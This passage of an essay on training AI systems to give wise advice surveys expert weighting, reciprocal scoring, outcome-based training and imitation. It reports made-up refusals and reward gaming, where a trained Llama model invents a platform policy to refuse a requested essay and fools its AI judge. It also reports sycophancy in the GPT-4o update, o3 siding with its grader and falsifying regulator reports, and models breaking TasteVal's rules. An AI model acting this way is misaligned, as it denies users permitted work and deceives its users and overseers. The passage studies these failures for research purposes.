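OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

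The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including ones to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who is told that quitting their job is brave may well press thumbs-up, but that rating doesn't measure how the decision turns out.

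Before the release, experienced OpenAI staff talked to the new version, and some of these expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no measurement to support the testers' unease. The automated tests it did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

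OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns like these block a release even when the measurements look good. The episode gives some support for using expert ratings, because a few experts noticed a problem that users' ratings had rewarded, though they couldn't say what it was. They were also specialists in how the model should behave, not in the subjects users asked about. A reward model fitted to their scores might have penalized something about the tone without penalizing the endorsement of bad decisions.

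This is one company's account of one release, in which several things changed at once, so it can't show how much damage the thumbs-up data did on its own.

### What models learn from automated graders

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, where no person rated the replies, trained models learned to mislead a larger AI judge. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. A trained version of Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a marker suggesting that its reply had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the model's replies and found the same strategy in all of them.

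The larger judge gave such replies high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the trick. The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing section of a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The model took a long time to learn the trick. Scores from the larger judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Reading the model's replies early in training would have revealed little wrong, and a developer who watched only the scores would have taken the jump for a breakthrough. Two other models trained in the same way scored much lower on the benchmark, so such an extreme result isn't inevitable.

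A self-congratulatory refusal would not fool a diplomat, so having people read a sample of the answers protects against this sort of failure, even if AI judges do most of the grading. It protects less well against fabricated statistics like those in Wen and colleagues' study, which fooled careful readers.

The work on o3 raises a separate worry, reward-seeking. Besides the broken-promise test, Højmark and colleagues ran one in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. Again, beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's behavior but a large effect on the late version's.

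The team also used beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's supposed preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the results changed little between versions, so the later ones hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they were taught.

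The increase was small or uncertain on some of the tests. The graders were also automated, so training on people's ratings may not have the same effect.

### Are experts harder to fool?

None of these experiments trained a model on experts' ratings of wisdom and then checked its judgment independently. The raters were crowd workers, website users, freelance readers, students and other AI models, and the questions with a clear right answer were mostly about facts, reading or code. Gu and colleagues came closest by training a model on two researchers' taste in research ideas, but the same two researchers judged the results.

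The experiments also don't compare experts with lay people directly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their raters' skill. The tests with irrelevant neuroscience did compare the two groups, but not on text from a model trained for approval.

A study by Sharma and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Crowd workers without internet access compared two replies to a misconception, one persuasive but false and the other a correction that explained the error. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Specialists find more of the misconceptions in their own field easy, so they should be fooled less often there. For example, a retired diplomat would reject a false claim about how ceasefire commissions work that might persuade a schoolteacher.

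Training can erode this advantage, though, by removing mainly the errors that experts catch. Something like this happened to the ten programming students, who had the right skills for their task. They tended to check first for a few common kinds of bug and then run some simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs contained fewer of those bugs and often passed the tests, and nine of the ten students made more mistakes judging them than before.

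Time may matter as much as expertise. The answer key for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who read with no time limit. Wen and colleagues' readers were also experienced, but they had three minutes, and the passage alone would have taken about 15 at an ordinary reading speed. The two groups differed in other ways too, and only Wen and colleagues' readers saw a model's arguments for the wrong answer. Even so, a developer who gives former ambassadors three minutes per draft would be repeating the conditions under which those readers did worse than a coin toss.

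## What could make the training signal follow good judgment more closely?

A developer who gives five diplomats plenty of time to rate each draft still has to decide how much weight to give each rating. Equal weights make sense only if the diplomats are about equally good judges. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test this, and analysts have since used it on subjects including volcanoes and food poisoning.

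### Weighting experts by their record

In Cooke's method, known as the classical model, experts answer the study's questions, whose answers nobody can check yet. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert typically gives three numbers (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first number, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. If an expert gets these percentages right, about one true value in ten should fall outside the range from the first number to the third.

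Each expert then gets two scores. The first, for accuracy, is roughly the chance that an expert whose percentages were right would do at least this badly through bad luck:

accuracy = probability that a χ² variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of calibration questions. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. For each interval, p is the share of true values that should fall in it (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and s is the share that did. The second score measures information and is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

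Suppose three diplomats answer ten questions about past truces, such as how many violations observers reported in the first month. The information scores below are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

| Diplomat | True values in each of the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 69% |
| Lind | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 31% |
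| Osei | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

Osei gave the narrowest ranges and might well sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but Osei's opinion gets almost no weight because six of the ten true values fell outside those ranges. Analysts usually go further and give zero weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off.

Differences like these are common among real experts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies and found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

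Experts are also poor at telling which of their colleagues are accurate. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. Senior experts don't always perform best. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants were weighted by their answers to 14 calibration questions, and two surgical residents, who were still in training, received 93% of the weight.

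It is less certain whether the weights improve the final answer. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies, but in only 62% of cases in the World Health Organization study *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*. Both comparisons measure performance as the product of accuracy and information, which is also the formula that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that this may have favoured Cooke's method in an earlier comparison, where it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases.

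A fairer measure is how close the panel's middle estimate came to the truth, because the formula doesn't reward that closeness. Simply averaging the experts' best guesses gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted panels, and 1.46 times as large as those of panels that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. So most of the improvement came from asking experts how unsure they were. The weights themselves reduced the typical error by only about 12%, and even that figure is probably too high, since the same questions seem to have been used both to set the weights and to test them.

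The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out each possible set of three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

Similar questions create a further problem. Suppose all ten truces in the example took place in one region, and an unexpected peace conference made them all last longer. A well-calibrated diplomat would then miss many of the answers because of a single surprise. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated this kind of dependence and found that a test meant to fail 5% of perfectly calibrated experts could fail up to 68%. Adding similar questions helps only up to a point. If every pair of questions has a correlation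 of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide as much information as about 15 independent ones.

Developers can also weight AI judges by their track records. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted AI models by how much probability they had given to the right answers on a sample of exam questions. With three strong models, weighting hardly mattered. On one set of questions, accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for equal weights. With seven models of mixed quality on a harder set, weighting raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%. But the best single model scored 88.0%, so a developer could have done as well by using the sample questions to pick one judge.

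All this evidence concerns estimates of quantities or answers to exam questions, not ratings of advice. Colson and Cooke warn that performance on general knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's field, and a record of estimating how long truces last may be an equally poor guide to skill at marking drafts. A closer test would use drafts as the calibration questions. A developer could take twenty drafts about past truces, insert a false date or remove a crucial condition in half of them, and see which diplomats mark those drafts down. That would show who reads carefully and knows the field. It would not justify giving those diplomats' priorities more weight, such as how they value soldiers' lives against a stronger position in the spring, so the weights should apply only to ratings of a draft's factual basis.

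### Scoring opinions that no event will test

Some factual questions in the ceasefire advice can never be settled. If the minister accepts the truce, nobody will learn how many people would have died without it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters on such questions for how well they predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. Two panels of diplomats would estimate the deaths separately, and each diplomat would earn more the closer their estimate was to the other panel's median.

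The method depends on the truth being the easiest answer for careful strangers to converge on. Karger and colleagues tested it on questions whose answers later became known, and forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as forecasters paid for getting the outcome right. They also had separate groups estimate something nobody could observe directly, the effects of different Covid-19 policies, and the groups' estimates were similar.

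However, the payment discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. A diplomat with a private source might believe that a refusal would lead to 8,000 deaths, but expect the other panel to say 3,000. The diplomat would then earn most by saying 3,000. If everyone on both panels has read the same mistaken briefing about shells, they will also be paid well for repeating it. In this respect, an expert under reciprocal scoring is like a reward model, which is also scored on how well it predicts a panel.

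Another method is designed to use knowledge that most people lack. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to give their own answer and predict what share of others will agree with it. They then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

If 100 diplomats are asked whether the enemy is short of shells, 60 might say yes because they read the briefing, and 40 might say no because they also read a later correction. The 60 don't know about the correction, so they expect 85% of their colleagues to say yes. The 40 know that many colleagues missed it, so they expect 60%. The average prediction is 75%. Only 60% actually said yes, which is less than predicted, so the method picks "no", the minority answer. Across questions on subjects such as US state capitals, skin lesions and the price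 of art, Prelec and colleagues found that the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The "surprisingly popular" method works only if somebody on the panel knows better. When all five diplomats wrongly believe in the shortage and expect the others to, "yes" gets 100% of both the votes and the predictions, so the method can't detect the error. It can also promote a fringe belief. If ten diplomats in a hundred believe a false rumour that hardly anyone else has heard of, the rumour will be more popular than the other ninety predicted.

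Neither study trained an AI on the results. A developer could use both methods to check the factual premises in a draft before anyone rates it. The methods would be misleading on questions of value, because each produces an answer even when there is no fact for the panel to find.

### Waiting for the consequences

A rater who scores advice as soon as it arrives has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a main reason training on human feedback goes wrong. In one of their settings, an AI model helps customers choose products. If it glosses over a missing feature, a customer who hasn't yet used the product rates it well, so training on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction while making their purchases worse.

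Liang and colleagues propose collecting the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. Real consequences can take months to arrive, so they use a language model to simulate them. In the shopping case, the customer "buys" the product, sees in the simulation whether it has the desired feature, and then gives the rating. Models trained this way served customers better than models trained on immediate ratings, and they also did better at recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. Liang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the AI's own understanding of the world, because the rater no longer depends on a forecast that the AI's wording has influenced.

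The method works best when the simulator has the fact that the rater lacks. It can look up whether a product has a feature, for example. But if a war simulator relies on the mistaken briefing, the enemy runs out of shells in two weeks and draft B looks excellent. Such a simulation might still expose vague advice. If a draft says "accept, but stay vigilant", someone has to decide what the minister does next before the simulation can continue, and the diplomats would see whether the minister had understood the phrase as they did.

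Knowing the outcome also biases raters. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports experiments in which people judged the same decision more harshly when they learned that it had turned out badly. A diplomat who watches one simulated truce collapse may lower their rating of advice that was right to accept a 30% risk of collapse.

Running many simulations reduces the effect of luck. Suppose draft A leads to a good result in 70% of simulated futures and draft B in 50%, and the diplomats choose the draft with more good results, tossing a coin if the drafts tie. If they see one future for each draft, they will prefer A 60% of the time. If they see 25 for each, they will prefer A about 93% of the time. Simulations have this advantage over real consequences, which happen only once. But running more of them doesn't correct a simulator that is wrong about the shells,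 since it will make the same error every time.

### Training on what happened

Training on forecasts with real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on about 7,000 resolved news questions, with a reward that didn't depend on anyone's approval, and it became more accurate and much better calibrated. The best AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best people. For the parts of a draft that amount to short-range forecasts, outcomes are a better training signal than diplomats' ratings.

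The main drawback is that a single outcome carries little information. If a truce has a 70% chance of holding, an adviser who says 70% will get a better Brier score on average than one who says 80%, but only by 0.01, while luck moves the difference between their scores by about 0.09 on each question. It would take roughly 340 resolved questions like this one for the better adviser's average lead to be twice the usual error from luck. A developer can find that many questions in the news every week, but there have been far fewer well-documented ceasefires, and many of them happened too long ago to resemble the next one.

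Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. Turtel and colleagues used questions whose outcomes were already on record, so the model could not influence them. But a model that advises on a truce could influence whether it holds. If the model is rewarded for correctly predicting a collapse, it has an incentive to recommend patrols that make one more likely. A developer could avoid this by training only on events that the model does not advise on.

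### Forecasts as a laboratory for arguments

Outcomes can also improve ratings indirectly, by showing experts what to reward. In a plan for Forethought, Finnveden suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months as a "lab" for learning which kinds of argument, and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to accurate conclusions. Experts would then apply those lessons when rating arguments about the more distant future, where outcomes won't be known in time.

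In such an experiment, a developer could instruct some AI systems to argue mostly from historical analogies and others to break a question into steps. The developer would check that the systems followed the instructions, then compare the forecasts of people who read the arguments. Finnveden wants findings that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tends to work well/poorly". A very long prompt that improves forecasts for no apparent reason would have little use, because nobody could judge whether it should still work on a question that takes ten years to resolve.

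The plan also includes an adversarial test. One team would try to make its AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether the people it advised noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead people about long-range questions, where nobody would ever find out. The test would be valuable even if the rest of the plan failed, because it directly measures how easily an AI can fool its raters.

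Everything depends on whether lessons from the next few months carry over to later years, and there is a simple reason to think that some won't. Suppose a front line has a 2% chance of shifting in any given month. "Things will stay as they are" is then a very good argument over short periods and a bad one over long ones:

| Period | Chance that the line has not moved |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% |
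| 3 months | 94% |
| 12 months | 78% |
| 5 years | 30% |

A laboratory that used only three-month questions would teach experts to reward this argument, and they would then give high ratings to the wrong forecasts about the distant future. It is better to estimate the monthly risk and let it accumulate, but the short-range data would hardly show the advantage of doing so.

Other evidence is mixed on whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones. But in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-range questions, yet their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight.

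Researchers could test the assumption in stages. They would learn which arguments work on questions of one to three months, record which ones they expect to work at twelve months, and then check. For longer periods, Finnveden proposes training models only on text from before some date, perhaps 3 or 30 years ago, and testing which kinds of reasoning lead them to correct answers about what happened next. Finnveden reports no results, and the difficulty of reliably dating old documents affects this test too. If the ranking of arguments stayed much the same from three months to ten years, experts would have good grounds for using it on questions about 2050. Otherwise, they would at least know which lessons to drop.

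### Learning from journals' decisions

Many professions already have long records of judgments, which a developer could use without hiring anyone. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on where academic papers were published. They turned each paper into a short pitch containing its research question and theory but not its methods or results. The model had to predict which of four journal tiers the paper was published in, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

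In management research they also gave the test to people and to leading AI models:

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on 4,479 published papers | 59.2% |
| Journal editors and editorial board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Eleven leading AI models from March 2026, average | 31.1% |

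The majority votes exclude ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors, and each pitch had only about three editors' ratings. A larger panel might have done better. Still, the small model's lead is substantial, and the training was cheap. Similar training in seven other fields produced models well above chance, and the best reached 85.5% in psychology. The trained models were more confident when they were right, whereas the editors' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

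The untrained models did poorly partly because of where they drew the lines between tiers. Six of the eleven put no pitches in the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two pitches and asked which came from the better journal, three leading models were right 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training on journal decisions and 84.3% after it. So these models could already judge fairly well which idea was better, and training improved this, but by much less than the gap between 59% and 31% suggests.

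Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar leniency in *SoundnessBench*, where models judged whether a proposed experiment could test its hypothesis. The labels came from the scores conference reviewers had given the finished papers. Twelve models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had found unsound. Telling the models to be strict reduced this to 20%, but they then recognised only 36% of the sound proposals, down from 92%. The stricter instructions mostly raised the models' threshold for approval without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, so some kind of training signal is needed.

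Publication may not be the right training signal, because a journal's decision reflects not only a paper's quality but also its methods and results, the reputation of its authors, current fashion and the editors' taste. Gong and colleagues call the journal's tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit, and warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel work. The editors who did badly on the test may have been judging the ideas on their merits, as a developer would want.

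When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so much of what it had learned survived. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it had relied heavily on details of presentation. This is a better test of whether the models learned more than surface cues than the evidence Gong and colleagues cite, which is that untrained versions of the same models performed close to chance. Training could have improved on chance just by teaching the models which phrases and topics go with which journal tier.

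Standards also change. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches and put too many of them in the top tier, while the same model trained on newer papers scored 58.3%. Using citations instead of journals wouldn't remove these problems. *TastyBench* ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations, a measure its developers call flawed because it covers only published work and may partly reflect authors' fame or access to computing power.

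SoundnessBench shows one way to check a record like this. Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results or the reviewers' scores. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers found unsound, so the reviewers' labels alone don't explain the models' leniency.

A foreign ministry's archive would need the same kind of check. It records which advice past ministers accepted, and a model could probably learn to predict that very well. But the accepted advice includes both wise advice and advice that only told the minister what he or she wanted to hear, so a model trained on the archive could learn to flatter even if no rater had rewarded flattery.

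### Scoring choices by their results

In AI research, a developer can often run the recommended experiment and see what happens. *TasteVal*, the October 2026 benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, scores models' choices of experiments this way. Each model has 40 hours on a single processor to run the experiments it proposes and produce its best solution. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's efficiency is 2. The writing style of the proposals doesn't directly affect the result.

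Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each task as the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency is 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain. But the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On this evidence, AI models can already choose experiments at least as well as good researchers, including researchers who have recently worked at leading AI companies.

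However, *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and doesn't test its judgment about whether the problem is worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that can be scored quickly and with little noise. Such tasks are unusual in research and very unusual in politics.

To see how much this mattered, they removed the scoring function from four tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both drops are in the expected direction, but with only four tasks, neither is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human researchers could see their scores. The models built their own tests, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. An adviser on the ceasefire is always in this position, because it has to decide for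 itself what would count as success.

*TasteVal* is a test, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not train any models on it. Training on results like these would be a form of outcome training, with similar strengths. It would also require checks for cheating, since some models tried to raise their scores by breaking the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking their work. An auditor found no such violations in the newest models' final submissions.

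### Imitating chosen advisers

Leong would have developers choose people they consider wise and train a separate model to imitate each one, instead of scoring a model's advice. They would start with a model trained on general text, train it further on serious discussion and published philosophy, then on the writings of everyone selected, and finally on each person's own words. Ideally, they would use no reinforcement learning, so the model would have no score to exploit.

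Leong argues that imitation is a safer target than wisdom. If a model trained to imitate a particular diplomat makes a mistake, the mistake is about what the diplomat would say, and the developer can check by asking the diplomat. Finding out that a piece of advice was unwise may take years, and may happen only after the advice has contributed to a war. The developer can also look for questions on which the model is unsure, ask the diplomat those questions, and follow up on any answers that seem to contradict each other. If the person being imitated has died, the developer can hold back some of their writing from training and use it to test the model's predictions.

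A minister could consult several imitations, and their disagreements would give the minister reason not to trust any one of them too much. Leong thinks people would be more likely to accept without question the advice of a single AI trained to be wise. Keeping the imitations separate also avoids blending different people's views, which Leong objects to in training on many raters.

Some weak points are practical. The wisest people may refuse permission, and those who are dead can't provide more data. Payment may lead living advisers to say what the developer wants to hear, although Leong thinks this is less of a problem than with paid raters, because the advisers are paid to be themselves. A model might also learn a different goal while appearing to imitate faithfully, even if it is trained without reinforcement learning.

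Choosing whom to imitate is a deeper difficulty. Leong accepts that the choice is subjective but replies that choosing raters is subjective too, and that naming the advisers at least makes the choice visible. That is fair, but the developer still has the problem that the classical model was meant to solve. Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy, so a developer who picks the most celebrated diplomats may get hedgehogs. Calibration questions would help, because the developer could give them to candidates before choosing among them.

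A model trained to imitate an expert can also pick up the expert's voice more easily than the expert's judgment. If it learns by predicting a diplomat's next word, it gets credit for every characteristic phrase, while the decision to accept or refuse a truce may take up one word in a thousand. The model could then sound like a wise person and still recommend the wrong thing, which is the same problem that polish causes in training on ratings. Gong and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. Their models learned only from the decisions and did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason its way to the same decisions, which scored 40.3%.

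Leong reports no experiments, but a first one would be fairly simple. A developer could take a diplomat's memos about forty past negotiations, remove the recommendations from ten of them, train a model on the rest, and ask it what the diplomat recommended in those ten. Comparing its answers with those of a model not trained on the diplomat's work would show whether it had learned anything about the decisions. A panel could rate the prose separately, and a model that improved much more in style than in predicting the recommendations would have learned mainly to sound like the diplomat.
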